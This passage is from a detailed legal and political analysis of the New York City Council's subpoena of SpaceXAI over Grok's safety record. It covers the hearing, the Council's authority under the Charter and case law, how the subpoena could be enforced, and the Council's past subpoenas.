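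But surprise doesn't prove that Castillo Madrid knew about Kim's lawsuit against the company. Menin would need evidence such as an email or a briefing note, and she does not seem to have produced any. It would also have suited the company for Castillo Madrid not to know. If she did know, it would have been much safer to say that she couldn't discuss pending litigation, which nobody could have called a lie.

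De La Rosa criticized AI companies more broadly. She described them as "unable to produce answers to basic questions", though The Riverdale Press' headline applies that phrase to SpaceXAI. She raised concerns about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and concluded that the companies "cannot self-regulate".

A disappointing hearing isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a company with good safeguards can still send a poor witness. The record of Grok's images is much better evidence for De La Rosa's view than the gaps in Castillo Madrid's testimony. Menin had also been unhappy with the other four companies' answers on October 5, so some of the Council's frustration was with the industry rather than with this witness.

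### Evasion, poor preparation or the wrong witness?

Some of the questions do seem to have been outside Castillo Madrid's job. She could not be expected to explain how a particular image got past Grok's filters or why a supervisor fired an engineer, and the Council had not asked in its subpoena for anyone who could.

However, if colleagues had briefed her, she could have addressed most of the subjects, including the company's rules on sexualized images, what it changed in January and its current number of safety staff. SpaceXAI also had advance notice, because De La Rosa had told CNBC before the hearing about three of the four subjects on which she later found the companies' answers lacking, as Bot Mutiny reported.

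Lack of time is also a weak excuse, since the company had eighteen days to prepare and could watch what the Council asked its four competitors on October 5.

Poor preparation is therefore the most likely explanation for Castillo Madrid's own conduct, and SpaceXAI is mainly responsible for that because it chose the witness and decided what to tell her. It is harder to say whether the company kept her uninformed on purpose, since it would have done much the same if it had given the hearing very little thought. Her offer to look into a "specific instance" sounds evasive, given that Grok's images had already led to investigations and lawsuits, but people who haven't been told much also give answers like that.

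The Council could have made evasion easier to identify. If it had sent written questions a week ahead, such as how many people worked on Grok's safety that month, a failure to answer would have been the company's decision rather than a gap in one manager's knowledge. Members could also have asked Castillo Madrid who prepared her and what they gave her to read. Answering would have been well within her job, and her answers would have tested Menin's suspicion about Kim better than another question about his dismissal.

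In an article dated October 23, De La Rosa told The Riverdale Press that the committee had "letters prepared for follow-up". She did not say what the committee asked in them or whether it had sent them. BKReader also reported that the committee planned legislation and further correspondence. The most useful data to request would be SpaceXAI's monthly count of requests for sexualized images of real people since December 2025, and the share that Grok refused. The company may not keep such a count, but if it does, the figures would be far better evidence of whether the January changes worked than one image of Menin.

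## What gives a city council the power to summon a private company?

SpaceXAI can ignore De La Rosa's follow-up letters, just as it ignored Menin's first invitation. But section 29 of the City Charter gives the Council the legal power to compel an answer, and a state law covering every city in New York adds some support. New York judges were reading such powers broadly by 1939, so the Council had a good claim to SpaceXAI's testimony. The weakest part of that claim was probably the way Menin issued the subpoena, rather than the subject of the inquiry.

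### The Charter and state law

Section 29, in the text that American Legal Publishing hosts, first sets out who may investigate and what. The full Council, "acting as a committee of the whole", and each standing or special committee may investigate "any matters within its jurisdiction" that relate to:

- the property, affairs or government of the city, or of a county within it;
- any other powers of the Council;
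- the carrying out of the Charter, or of any laws relating to the city or a county within it.

A standing committee, such as the Committee on Technology, is permanent and has a fixed subject. The Council sets up a special committee for a particular task.

Section 29 also lets any standing or special committee require the attendance of "such persons as it may deem necessary", question them under oath, and demand books, papers and other evidence related to the inquiry. It doesn't exempt private companies, and a committee can summon a witness who has no contract with the city and isn't suspected of breaking a law.

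In January, Menin spoke of pursuing businesses that flouted the Council's laws, which would have fitted the last item on the list. The SpaceXAI inquiry fits better under "any other powers of the council", because it was about whether to pass new laws. Section 21 of the Charter, reproduced in nyc-laws' *Chapter 2*, makes the Council the city's legislature. Under the same section, a list of particular powers elsewhere in the Charter doesn't narrow that role unless the Charter specifically provides that it does.

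Section 20(21) of the state's General City Law, as published in the New York State Senate's *Grant of specific powers*, lets every city investigate "all matters of concern to the city or its inhabitants" and use subpoenas to make witnesses attend. This covers more than the city's own affairs, since something can concern the inhabitants without involving city government. Another subdivision lets cities protect the safety, health and general welfare of inhabitants and visitors, and regulate businesses for that purpose.

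In other ways the state law is less useful to the Council than the Charter. It mentions witnesses but not documents, and it is subject to the state's constitution and general laws. It also gives the power to "every city" without naming the official or committee that may use it, an omission that later caused trouble for a council member in Binghamton.

### Herlands v. Surpless

The main precedent on the Council's subpoenas arose from a dispute within city government. In June 1938 the Council appointed a special seven-member committee to investigate the administration of unemployment relief. That November the mayor ordered William Herlands, the city's commissioner of investigation, to investigate largely the same subject.

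In May 1939 the committee's chairman got a judge to sign a subpoena for Herlands. He had four days to appear with his reports, his communications with the mayor and many other records. The committee also summoned Adelaide Kelby, an examiner who had worked only on his investigation. Herlands asked the State Supreme Court to cancel both subpoenas. He said disclosing his material early would cut off leads and destroy much of its value.

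The committee replied that a court had no right to interfere with a legislature. Rosenman (1939), in *Herlands v. Surpless*, rejected that argument before considering Herlands's own. He wrote that the Council was "merely a local legislative body", not an equal of the state's courts. He reasoned that if its subpoenas could not be challenged in court, neither could those of the smallest village. The Council would also need the same court to punish a witness who defied it, and a court that can enforce a subpoena must also be able to cancel it.

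Herlands had therefore come to the right place, but he lost. Rosenman held that the power to make laws includes the power to gather facts for them. He relied on an old New York decision and on McGrain v. Daugherty, the US Supreme Court's 1927 ruling about Senate investigations. On this view, the Charter's investigation clause only restated a power legislatures already had. The Council could subpoena anyone, "providing only that their testimony or contents are relevant to the inquiry itself".

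That condition protects a witness less when the Council defines its inquiry broadly. If the Council had been investigating only sexualized images, SpaceXAI could have objected to questions about job losses. But Menin and Ejebe's letter covered six broad subjects, so SpaceXAI would have found it hard to call any question about AI irrelevant.

Rosenman also accepted that Herlands might be right to fear for his investigation, but said it was not a court's role to tell the Council how to use a power it had. He trusted the committee to keep sensitive material secret. His order could include a pause while Herlands asked the appeals court for a longer one.

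The Appellate Division affirmed the decision, and then so did the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court (Bailey 1947, *Frank v. Balog*). The ruling therefore carries much more weight than an ordinary trial court's, although a higher court that affirms a result doesn't necessarily adopt all of the judge's reasoning.

The Charter's investigation clause has changed since 1939, mostly in the Council's favor. It was then section 43, which let the Council appoint special committees to investigate the city's "property, affairs or government". The current clause, section 29, also allows investigations involving the Council's other powers and the laws relating to the city, and it gives standing committees the same authority as special ones.

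Herlands worked for the city, and questioning a city commissioner about a city department is ordinary legislative oversight. To justify summoning SpaceXAI, the Council needs a court case involving someone outside government.

### Witnesses from outside government

Frank v. Balog (1947) is such a case. The chairman of a Yonkers Common Council committee was investigating the city's affairs and had subpoenaed several people. On their lawyers' advice, they refused to appear, so he asked the court for a warrant that would let the sheriff bring them in.

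The witnesses argued that the chairman should have asked a judge to issue the subpoenas. Bailey disagreed, because the Yonkers charter gave subpoena power to the council and its authorized committees, and state procedural law let a committee's chairman sign them. One witness, Balog, also argued that the council could summon only city employees, and he was not one.

Bailey rejected this too. He wrote that municipal affairs included conditions affecting "the entire population of the City, not alone employees". If legislators can seek information about anything that might become the subject of a law, they can seek it from anyone who has it, subject to other legal limits. He gave the witnesses ten days to testify before he would grant the warrant, and the Appellate Division affirmed his decision.

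This reasoning helps the Council more than anything in Herlands does, because SpaceXAI was also an outsider with information that legislators wanted. But the ruling is clearer about who can be a witness than about what an inquiry can cover. The Yonkers committee was investigating the affairs of Yonkers, and nobody had asked the judge to decide whether a product sold around the world could be a municipal affair.

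Bailey also wrote that a court could not consider the reasonableness or subject matter of an investigation, or speculate about the council's motives. Taken literally, that would leave a witness with little to argue, and it is hard to reconcile with Rosenman's view that only the courts can determine the limits of the Council's power. The sensible way to combine the two views is for a judge to decide whether an inquiry falls within the Charter and for voters to decide whether it is wise. SpaceXAI would then have gained nothing by arguing that Menin wanted publicity, but it could still have argued that AI models were outside the city's authority.

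In 1940 the president of New York City's civil service commission made a similar argument when he refused to be sworn in before a Council investigator. He said the state legislature had created a complete system for running the civil service, which left the Council nothing to investigate. McLaughlin (1940) agreed in *In re Smith* that the Council could not interfere with the merit system itself. But the Council could still pass laws on the health, safety and welfare of civil servants, and that was enough to support the inquiry.

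SpaceXAI could have made a similar complaint, that the federal or state government, not the city, should regulate advanced AI. Under McLaughlin's approach, the Council wouldn't have to win that dispute before hearing a witness. It would only have to show that some of the inquiry concerned matters it could act on.

The commission's president also objected that the Council wanted to petition for officials' removal, not to write a law. McLaughlin thought this might have been a problem if the Council had relied only on an implied power, but the Charter expressly authorized investigations into the city's affairs. The Council's purpose in 2026 was easier to defend because members would also review several legislative proposals at the October 5 hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*.

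### Who may sign

Menin and Ejebe issued the SpaceXAI subpoena for a hearing of the Committee of the Whole, and news coverage does not mention a vote by the Council or a committee. Whether they could issue it without a vote depends on the Council's rules as well as the Charter.

In January 2026 Covington described two ways of issuing a subpoena. The chair of a standing committee may sign one after a majority of the committee votes for it, and the Speaker may sign one on behalf of a "select committee or legislative panel". But under the New York City Council's *Rules of the Council* (2023), a standing committee's subpoena may be signed by the chair after a vote "or the Speaker". This most naturally means that the Speaker can summon a witness before any standing committee without a vote by its members.

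However, the Committee of the Whole is not a standing committee. A separate rule makes the Speaker its chair and lets her convene it at any time, but the subpoena rule doesn't mention it. Menin would have had to argue that it counts as a "select committee or legislative panel". "Legislative panel" seems a reasonable fit, since it would be odd if the Speaker could sign a subpoena for a small panel of members but not for the committee she leads.

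The 2023 text may differ slightly from the rules that applied in September 2026. The Council began its 2024 session by continuing the earlier rules (New York City Council, 2024). In October 2025 it passed revisions that Citizens Union (2025), a good-government group, had called the most significant in more than a decade. Weinberg (2025), in *Testimony before the City Council Committee on Rules, Privileges and Elections*, told members in September 2025 that most of the draft was tidying up. He also discussed substantive changes, but none concerned subpoenas.

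The Council elected that November began its term under those revised rules. citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Sandra Ung moves to continue the 2024-2025 rules* (2026) shows her moving on January 7 to keep them in force until the Council changes them, and the motion passed by voice vote. Later that month the rules committee approved amendments about standing committees, according to tldrgov's meeting summary, *Committee on Rules, Privileges, Elections, Standards and Ethics* (2026). tldrgov also reports that the committee approved two more in May, on committees' subjects and membership.

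Covington, writing after the October overhaul, said the provisions had not changed in recent years, so the rule on signing probably survived, perhaps under a new number. But Covington's summary omits the words "or the Speaker". The firm may have shortened the rule, or the Council may have removed those words. If the Council did, the Speaker would have lost her clearest authority to summon a witness before the Committee on Technology on her own signature.

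The Charter poses a bigger difficulty, because a Council rule can't grant a power that the Charter withholds. Section 29 lists the committee of the whole among the bodies that may investigate, but gives the power to compel testimony only to "any standing or special committee". SpaceXAI's lawyers could have argued that the drafters deliberately left the committee of the whole out of the second provision.

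The Council could have made a good case that a committee of the whole that meets about one subject is effectively a special committee, and the 2023 rules let the Speaker create special committees whenever she thinks them necessary. It could have added that a standing committee can have as few as five members, so SpaceXAI's reading would let five members summon a witness but not all 51 together. It could also have relied on Rosenman's view that the power to inquire comes with the power to legislate.

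A judge would probably have accepted those answers, but a 2007 case from Binghamton shows how they could have failed. City council member Anthony Massar, who chaired the council's Municipal and Public Affairs Committee, had seen local news reports that the Binghamton area had more sex offenders per capita than any other metropolitan area in the state. He decided to investigate and subpoenaed charities for records about housing and treating offenders.

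The city's lawyer had told Massar beforehand that he had no authority to do this. Three charities refused to comply, and in February 2007 the council confirmed at a work session that it had not authorized any subpoenas. Massar sent a second batch a few days later. When the charities refused again, he asked the State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoenas.

Lebous (2007), in *Matter of Massar (Family & Children's Socy. of Broome County)*, ruled against Massar. The judge agreed that the subject was of great public concern but said the only issue was whether one council member could issue subpoenas alone. He wrote that courts must strictly interpret laws that grant subpoena power, and that Binghamton's charter and code gave the power to investigate to the council, not to its committees or their chairs. Massar had also relied on section 20(21) of the General City Law, but Lebous held that it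 empowered the city, not a committee chair.

Menin was in a much better position than Massar. New York City's Charter gives subpoena power to committees, the Council's rules give the Speaker a role in signing subpoenas, and no report suggests that her colleagues objected. The full Council attended the hearing, whereas Massar's colleagues had disowned his investigation. The decision in Massar's case also wouldn't have bound a judge in Manhattan, because it came from a trial court in another county.

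But SpaceXAI's argument about the committee of the whole would have needed the same strict reading that defeated Massar. The company could also have cited an informal opinion from the New York Attorney General (1986), which advised that even a city charter could not authorize a single council member to conduct investigations. Menin had convened the committee, defined its inquiry and issued the subpoena. An opposing lawyer could have argued that this was an investigation by one member, even though the other fifty also sat on the committee.

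In the 1940 civil service case, a single member also acted for the Council. The Council had passed a resolution making each member of its special committee a "sub-committee of one" to question witnesses in private, and McLaughlin upheld this because the whole Council had expressly authorized it. Menin could have replied that the Council authorized her in the same way when it adopted its rules, though a standing rule about signatures is less explicit than a resolution about a particular investigation.

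The Council could have avoided most of this argument if the Committee on Technology had voted to summon SpaceXAI and De La Rosa had signed the subpoena. That subpoena would have followed the Charter and either version of the rule. Nobody has said that this was why the second hearing took place before that committee, but it would have been a good reason, because the Council could have issued a new subpoena through the committee before going to court if the company had stayed away again.

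### Is Grok a matter of city affairs?

None of these precedents involves an AI company, or any business whose product reaches New Yorkers over the internet. If SpaceXAI had challenged the subject of the inquiry, a judge would have had to reason from cases about relief payments, civil servants and the affairs of Yonkers.

The Council would have argued first that Grok affects city residents. New Yorkers use it, and a sexualized image can humiliate someone in Queens no matter where the company trained the model. In their letter, as Bot Mutiny quotes it from CNBC, Menin and Ejebe tied the inquiry to possible legislation "to protect New Yorkers". Under Bailey's definition, conditions that affect the city's whole population are municipal affairs. The Committee on Technology could also cite its assigned subject, which in the 2023 rules begins with "Technology in New York City".

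In Dairymen's League Cooperative Association v. Murtagh (1948), the Appellate Division let the city's commissioner of investigation subpoena a dairy cooperative's sales records during an inquiry into milk prices, partly because milk mattered to the health and well-being of the city's people. Very little of that milk can have been produced in the city, so it would be strange to treat software as beyond the city's concern just because it was written elsewhere.

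SpaceXAI's lawyers could have replied that the city also bought a great deal of milk for its own institutions, and that the court counted this in favor of that subpoena. The coverage of the hearings mentions no city contract for Grok. They could have added that the Charter limits investigations to matters "within its jurisdiction", which must exclude something. Grok works the same way in New York as in Chicago or Tokyo. If having local users were enough to make a product part of the "affairs of the city", every city council with similar powers could summon the maker of every phone, film and car.

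That objection is much stronger against some parts of the inquiry than others. Cities routinely look into products made elsewhere but sold locally, and a company that wants customers in New York should expect questions from New York's legislators about its product. But Coxon's warning that AI could end in human extinction is hard to describe as an affair of the city, because it applies equally everywhere. A city might still reasonably want to hear about it, and the state law's phrase "matters of concern to the city or its inhabitants" probably covers it.

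SpaceXAI would have had trouble using this as a reason not to appear at all. Some of the inquiry concerned consumer protection and privacy, which are much closer to a city's ordinary work, and the 1940 decision suggests that an inquiry into a proper subject can be valid even if the Council can't act on every related matter. If the court had jurisdiction over the company, a judge would probably have upheld the order to testify and dealt with disputed questions separately.

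The questions about sexualized images and about how Grok handles New Yorkers' data would have been among the easiest to defend. Devin Kim's dismissal had less to do with city affairs, but the Council could have justified asking about it by connecting it to whistleblower protection. Questions about the Pentagon's use of Grok would have been harder to justify, unless members could explain what a city law might do about it.

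## Could SpaceXAI have fought the subpoena, and could a court have enforced it?

SpaceXAI could have asked a judge to cancel the subpoena, or it could have stayed away and raised its objections after the Council sued. It would probably have lost either way, and a judge would then have ordered it to send a witness. Until that order, the company risked only $100 in fixed charges, plus any damages the Council could prove. The Council would also have struggled to make Musk testify in person if he stayed outside New York.

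### Two ways to reach a judge

Both sides' options come from the Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), New York's code of civil procedure.

Section 2304 lets a witness challenge a subpoena. Because the Council had called SpaceXAI to a hearing rather than a courtroom, the company would first have had to ask Menin to withdraw or change the subpoena. If she refused, it could have filed a motion to quash in the State Supreme Court, provided it did so "promptly" (New York State Senate, *Motion to quash, fix conditions or modify*, 2014). The judge could have cancelled the subpoena, narrowed it or attached conditions, such as a later date or a private session for sensitive answers.

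A witness who moves to quash a subpoena without first asking the issuer to withdraw or change it gives the other side an easy argument. In a Brooklyn case (New York State Courts, 2024), the plaintiffs argued that a motion to quash was premature because the witness had never asked them to withdraw the subpoena. SpaceXAI replied to the Council before October 5, and if it asked for changes in that reply, it had already taken this step.

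Under section 2308(b), the Council could have asked the same court to compel SpaceXAI to comply, and a judge who found that the subpoena "was authorized" would have had to order compliance.

SpaceXAI didn't need to go to court first with a motion to quash. A witness can wait for the motion to compel and raise the same objections then, as Rochester's former police chief, La'Ron Singletary, did in 2021. Waiting is cheaper, and the other side may never sue. Moving to quash mainly helps the witness appear to have a legal objection rather than to be ignoring the subpoena.

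### The first penalties are small

Section 2308(b), which the New York State Senate's *Disobedience of subpoena* reproduces in full, provides for the following:

| Consequence | When it applies | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order to comply | The judge finds that the subpoena was authorized | The judge has no choice |
| Court costs | The judge may add them to the order | $50 |
| Penalty, owed to the issuer | The witness failed to comply | $50 |
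| Damages, owed to the issuer | The failure caused a loss | No fixed limit |
| Sheriff's warrant | The judge may have the witness brought to the hearing | None stated |
| Jail | The witness attends but refuses, without reasonable cause, to answer a proper question or produce something the subpoena demanded | Until the witness complies, with a court review at least every 90 days |

The judge's order compels compliance, while damages only repay a loss. Covington's summary mistakenly says that the damages compel compliance, and it mentions only a $50 penalty. In *Calderon v Holland*, published on Justia, the judge read the costs and the penalty as separate sums of up to $50 each, or up to $100 in total.

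Damages have no cap, but the Council would have had trouble showing what it lost through SpaceXAI's absence, because it held its October 5 hearing anyway, with four other companies. It probably couldn't have counted on recovering its lawyers' fees either. In the Binghamton case, Lebous awarded the three winning charities the costs of the motion but denied every request for attorney's fees.

The sheriff's warrant is a stronger remedy. In *Matter of Bobby D. Assoc. v Park*, a New York appeals court reversed a judge who had refused to issue one after the other side ignored both a subpoena and a court order. But that subpoena came from a court, and the warrant named an individual. A New York sheriff can't bring in a company, or one of its managers from Texas.

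A judge can jail a witness who comes to the hearing and refuses to answer, without first finding contempt. Other serious consequences require that finding. The power to jail would not have helped Menin with Castillo Madrid, who gave vague answers but does not seem to have refused any question. The judge would have had to write the unanswered question into the warrant, and "I don't know" counts as an answer even if it is not believed.

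### Contempt comes after a court order

Because the Council issued the subpoena, it would have needed an order under section 2308(b), and then evidence that SpaceXAI had disobeyed that order, before a judge could find the company in contempt. If a court had issued the subpoena, section 2308(a) would have let a judge treat SpaceXAI's absence on October 5 as contempt straight away.

New York's Judiciary Law distinguishes two kinds of contempt. Criminal contempt punishes defiance, with up to 30 days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. Civil contempt is meant to make someone obey, so a judge can jail a person who is able to comply until they do. If the disobedience caused no provable loss, the standard civil fine is $250 plus the other side's costs and expenses, so neither the civil nor the criminal fine would have been a significant expense for SpaceX.

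Judges have sometimes gone much further. In December 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed Donald Trump while investigating his company's finances. This was also a nonjudicial subpoena. Justice Arthur Engoron ordered Trump in February 2022 to testify and hand over documents. In April, after James complained that the documents had not arrived, Engoron held Trump in civil contempt and fined him $10,000 a day. Trump paid $110,000, and the Appellate Division upheld the fine in 2023.

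SpaceX could easily have afforded even a fine of that size, but its managers would have had to explain to shareholders why the company was disobeying a judge. The Trump fines started almost five months after the subpoena. On a similar timetable, SpaceXAI would have faced its first fine in February 2027.

### How Rochester got its police chief to testify

Rochester's city council went through most of this process with Singletary. It was investigating how officials had handled the death of Daniel Prude, a Black man who died in March 2020 after police restrained him. The public didn't learn about the death until September, and Mayor Lovely Warren fired Singletary on September 14. He and Warren gave conflicting accounts of what he had told her in private, so only he could give his side.

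The Rochester City Council hired an outside law firm to run the inquiry and authorized its president to sign subpoenas. The dates come mainly from the council's *Verified Petition* (2020) and later papers in the case.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2020 | The council issued a subpoena for Singletary's testimony and documents |
| October 5 | The council completed service, after three failed attempts to hand him the subpoena at home |
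| November 6 | Singletary was due to testify but did not |
| December 16 | The council asked the State Supreme Court to compel him |
| January 7, 2021 | His lawyer signed papers opposing the request |
| January 11 | The council replied |
| January 19 | The two sides settled |
| February 5 | Singletary testified |

Singletary's objections changed. In October he claimed the subpoena didn't bind him because he no longer worked for the city, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-chief not cooperating with probe of Daniel Prude's death*. Andrew Celli, the lawyer leading the investigation, answered that the city's charter covered "witnesses" of any kind. Celli also relied on the Yonkers case in *Affirmation of Andrew G. Celli, Jr* (2020).

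By December, Singletary was willing to testify only in a single session that would also cover two other inquiries, including one into his own claim against the city. Celli tried to arrange this, but the other offices ignored or rejected the idea.

Singletary made a different argument in court. His lawyer accepted that the council could summon him and said he would have come to an ordinary council hearing, but objected that a private law firm was asking the questions with no council member in the room. Singletary also complained about how the council had served him and that it had not paid his witness fee.

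Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Petitioner's Application* (2021) defended the arrangement on the grounds that the council had authorized the inquiry and its president had signed the subpoena. It said members stayed away from the questioning because the inquiry covered their own conduct. It also offered to have two members hear Singletary at a public meeting if the judge preferred, with the council paying the fee.

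That brief gives only the council's side, and no judge decided whether its arguments were right. Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel's *Rochester Investigation Documents* (2022) includes a "So Ordered Stipulation and Order of Dismissal", which means the judge signed the parties' settlement and closed the case.

Under the settlement, Singletary agreed to hand over personal records and answer questions at a public committee meeting, according to *Independent Investigation of the City of Rochester's Response* (Celli, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021). WROC's *Former Rochester police Chief La'Ron Singletary to be deposed in public session* reports a deadline of February 15. Singletary testified ten days early, for more than nine hours.

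Singletary said in that testimony that he had never refused to comply and had only wanted a judge to clarify the matter, according to Rochester Beacon's *Rochester's former police chief makes his case* (2021). That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the council, not Singletary, went to court, 40 days after he was supposed to testify. But resisting did allow him to give his version in public, whereas the other witnesses testified in private.

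The council waited about four and a half months for Singletary's testimony, including 51 days after it went to court. The New York City Council could reasonably have expected a similar wait if SpaceXAI had resisted and then settled. The case is weak evidence of who would have won, because a settlement sets no precedent and Singletary had conceded most of the legal points that SpaceXAI would have disputed.

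### Can New York compel a company from Texas?

Singletary lived in Rochester, so the council needed only one line of its petition to establish that the court had jurisdiction over him. SpaceX, by contrast, is incorporated and headquartered in Texas, and the AI business developed in California.

In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a state's courts can normally hear claims against a company that are unrelated to the state only if the company is incorporated or has its main office there. New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that registering to do business in New York doesn't change this.

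The Council would therefore have had to connect its demand to something SpaceXAI did in New York. Section 302 of the CPLR gives state courts power over an outside company that does business in New York, for claims that arise from that business. SpaceXAI offers Grok to New Yorkers, and the Council wanted to ask about Grok's risks to them. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court let an injured passenger and a dead driver's estate sue Ford in the states where the crashes happened. Ford had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere, but the Court found a sufficient connection because Ford had worked hard to sell the same models in those states.

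SpaceXAI could have replied that Ford was being sued, whereas the Council only wanted information from SpaceXAI. A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *Gucci America v. Li* (2014), when Gucci wanted records from the Bank of China for a lawsuit against other people. The judges held that a court needs jurisdiction over a witness as well as a defendant, and told the trial judge to examine how the bank's business in New York related to the demand.

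A state judge who followed that approach would probably have ordered SpaceXAI to testify about Grok's New York users. Questions less related to those users would have had a weaker connection to New York, so the Council would again have had difficulty compelling testimony about Grok's work for the Pentagon.

SpaceXAI would have had to dispute the court's power over it at the start. A company that asks a New York judge to protect its trade secrets without also raising that objection may lose the chance to raise it later.

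An objection to how the Council served the subpoena would have been weaker. Under section 2303, the Council had to deliver it in the same way as the papers that start a lawsuit. For a company, this generally means giving it to an officer, a manager or an agent who can accept it. The Council also had to pay the witness a small fee in advance. News reports don't say how the Council served SpaceXAI or whether it paid the fee, but it could have fixed a mistake in either by serving the subpoena again.

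### Trade secrets and burden

Before enforcing a nonjudicial subpoena, a judge usually asks whether the issuer had authority, whether the demand relates to a proper inquiry and whether that inquiry has some factual basis. Celli took this test from *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973), a case the head of the city's consumer agency brought against a moving company.

The Council could easily have met the factual test. *Myerson* requires an agency to have more than a few isolated customer complaints, and SpaceXAI already faced several lawsuits and a state investigation over Grok's images.

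A complaint about burden would also have failed, because the subpoena required so little. In *New York Shredding Corp. v. New York City Department of Investigation* (FindLaw), a city agency demanded payroll records, tax returns, minute books and records of scrap purchases over $50 from six businesses. The businesses called the demand massive, oppressive and a form of harassment. The judge ordered them to hand over everything except personnel files that the agency had agreed to stop seeking. SpaceXAI only had to provide one person for a morning, and the Council let her appear by video.

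The company had a stronger objection to the short notice. A judge might well have given it more than a week, but would still have expected the witness to appear.

SpaceXAI could have cited trade secrets in objecting to particular questions, such as how Grok's filters worked in detail, but that would not have excused it from sending a witness. In the Binghamton case, Lebous noted that even if the subpoenas had been valid, he would have had the charities black out confidential information before handing over their records. A judge could similarly have let SpaceXAI answer some questions in private.

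Confidentiality can defeat a subpoena altogether when the witness is the government. New York City's comptroller once subpoenaed messages about COVID-19 planning between Mayor Bill de Blasio and his first deputy. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to quash the subpoenas, according to Freeman (2021), in *The NYC Comptroller's Subpoenas for COVID-19-Planning-Related Communications Between Mayor de Blasio*. But a company protecting its product can't claim the public's interest in officials being able to give each other frank advice.

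### Could the Council have compelled Musk himself?

The subpoena named Musk but allowed another representative to appear, so a judge could hardly have punished him for sending one. If the Council had insisted on Musk himself, he could have avoided appearing by staying in Texas. That limit matters much less for companies, because a court with power over SpaceXAI can order it to send a suitable employee from Texas and fine the company if nobody comes.

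Section 2-b of the Judiciary Law lets New York courts subpoena a witness "found in the state", and a city council presumably can't reach further than a court. If Musk had been served while visiting Manhattan, he would have had a much weaker case for ignoring the subpoena. If he had been in Texas, the Council would have needed help from a Texas court. Most states have a simple procedure for summoning each other's witnesses, but it covers evidence for court cases, not council hearings. If Musk had been abroad, the Council would have had even fewer options, because it can't order an American home to testify, as federal courts sometimes can.

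The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had far more power over Musk than the City Council did, and it still needed more than a year to get him to testify again. He had testified twice in July 2022 in its investigation of his Twitter share purchases that year. The SEC subpoenaed him for another session in San Francisco on September 15, 2023, but he didn't come. On October 5 it asked a federal court there to enforce the subpoena.

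Musk argued that the SEC was harassing him and that the official who issued the subpoena lacked proper authority. Judge Laurel Beeler rejected both arguments in February 2024 and ordered him to testify. He challenged her ruling and lost, then missed his next testimony date, in September 2024, because he was in Florida for a SpaceX launch. The SEC asked for sanctions, but the judge declined to impose them because Musk had since testified, on October 3, and had offered to pay the SEC's travel costs of about $2,900.

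Federal securities law lets the SEC summon witnesses from anywhere in the United States, so Musk could not avoid a summons by staying in another state. The Council had no such power, and its inquiry was less about Musk's own conduct. The SEC wanted to know what he had personally done with his money, while the Council was asking about Grok's safeguards, which many people at SpaceXAI could have explained, some of them surely better than he could.

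### What each side risked in court

SpaceXAI had the most to gain from delay. The Rochester case took 51 days from petition to testimony, even with a settlement. In the scrap-metal case, the judge was still receiving papers more than four months after the subpoenas. An appeal could have added several months. In *Matter of Comptroller of the City of N.Y.* (2021), the trial judge ruled in December 2020 and the Appellate Division, First Department, ruled in August 2021. SpaceXAI would have had to ask for permission to stay silent during an appeal, but if it had succeeded, the Council might have voted on its AI bills before hearing from the company.

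SpaceXAI could also have won. If a judge had accepted its argument that the Charter gives the Committee of the Whole no subpoena power, other companies could have used the same argument until the Council changed its practice. But the victory would have been brief, because the Committee on Technology could have voted for a new subpoena the following week.

Losing in court would have been much worse for SpaceXAI than the $100. Its legal fees would have been many times that amount. The loss would also have given the Council a ruling that a city can question an AI company under oath, and an order that a judge could enforce through contempt. After months in court, the Council would probably have demanded more, starting with documents.

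The Council also had good reasons to avoid a lawsuit. A ruling in its favor would have made its next subpoena much harder to ignore, but a loss on jurisdiction would have been hard to undo, since most of the companies it wants to question about AI are headquartered in other states. Even a complete victory would only have enforced the subpoena as written, and SpaceXAI could have complied, after months of litigation, by sending Castillo Madrid.

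If the Council ever takes an AI company to court, it should do so over a subpoena that asks for a witness who knows how the product's safeguards work and a short list of documents about users in New York. The company would have more to object to, but the Council would get something useful if it won.

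## How often has the Council used subpoenas, and does the threat alone work?

The Council has rarely issued subpoenas, so it has had few chances to sue over one. News reports describe six occasions since 1990, and in the first five the Council wanted testimony or records about the city's own government. SpaceXAI appears to be the first private company it has subpoenaed. In September 2026, the threat of a subpoena seems to have worked on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not on SpaceXAI, and there are too few earlier cases to show which result is more typical.

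### The record since 1990

In 2004, The New York Sun's *City Council Issues Six Subpoenas to Mayoral Officials in Velella Probe* reported that the Council had previously used its subpoena power only twice since gaining it in 1990. Council committees were already issuing subpoenas in the 1930s, so the newspaper was presumably counting from a Charter revision.

| Year | Recipient | What the Council wanted | Outcome |
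|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | An official under Mayor Rudolph Giuliani | Testimony | Unclear |
| 2001 | The parks department | Spending records | Unclear |
| 2004 | Six current and former city officials | Testimony about a politician's early release from jail | The Speaker withdrew at least some of the subpoenas |
| 2005 | Rose DePinto, an education official | Testimony about an anti-bullying law | She testified six days later |
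| 2021 | The police department | Its contract for a robot dog | Unclear |
| 2026 | SpaceXAI | Testimony about AI safety | It missed the first date and testified eleven days later |

The list is probably incomplete. City & State's *Why can't the City Council get the NYPD to show up* says the Council has used subpoenas somewhat more often for documents than for people. Several experts told the magazine in 2023 that they couldn't recall the Council compelling anyone to testify since 2005. Harlacher's *Subpoenas for AIDS Officials* reports that a committee voted unanimously to subpoena two Giuliani officials. This may be the 1996 case, but the Sun counted only one official.

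The 2004 subpoenas concerned Guy Velella, a former state senator whom a city commission had released after three months of a one-year sentence in a bribery case. The Council summoned the commission's four members, who had all resigned that week, and two of its staff. But the Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency, told Speaker Gifford Miller that a Council subpoena could accidentally give witnesses immunity from prosecution. Miller backed down, according to the agency's *Statement from the Department of Investigation* (2004), though he still planned to hold the hearing.

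### The anti-bullying subpoena of 2005

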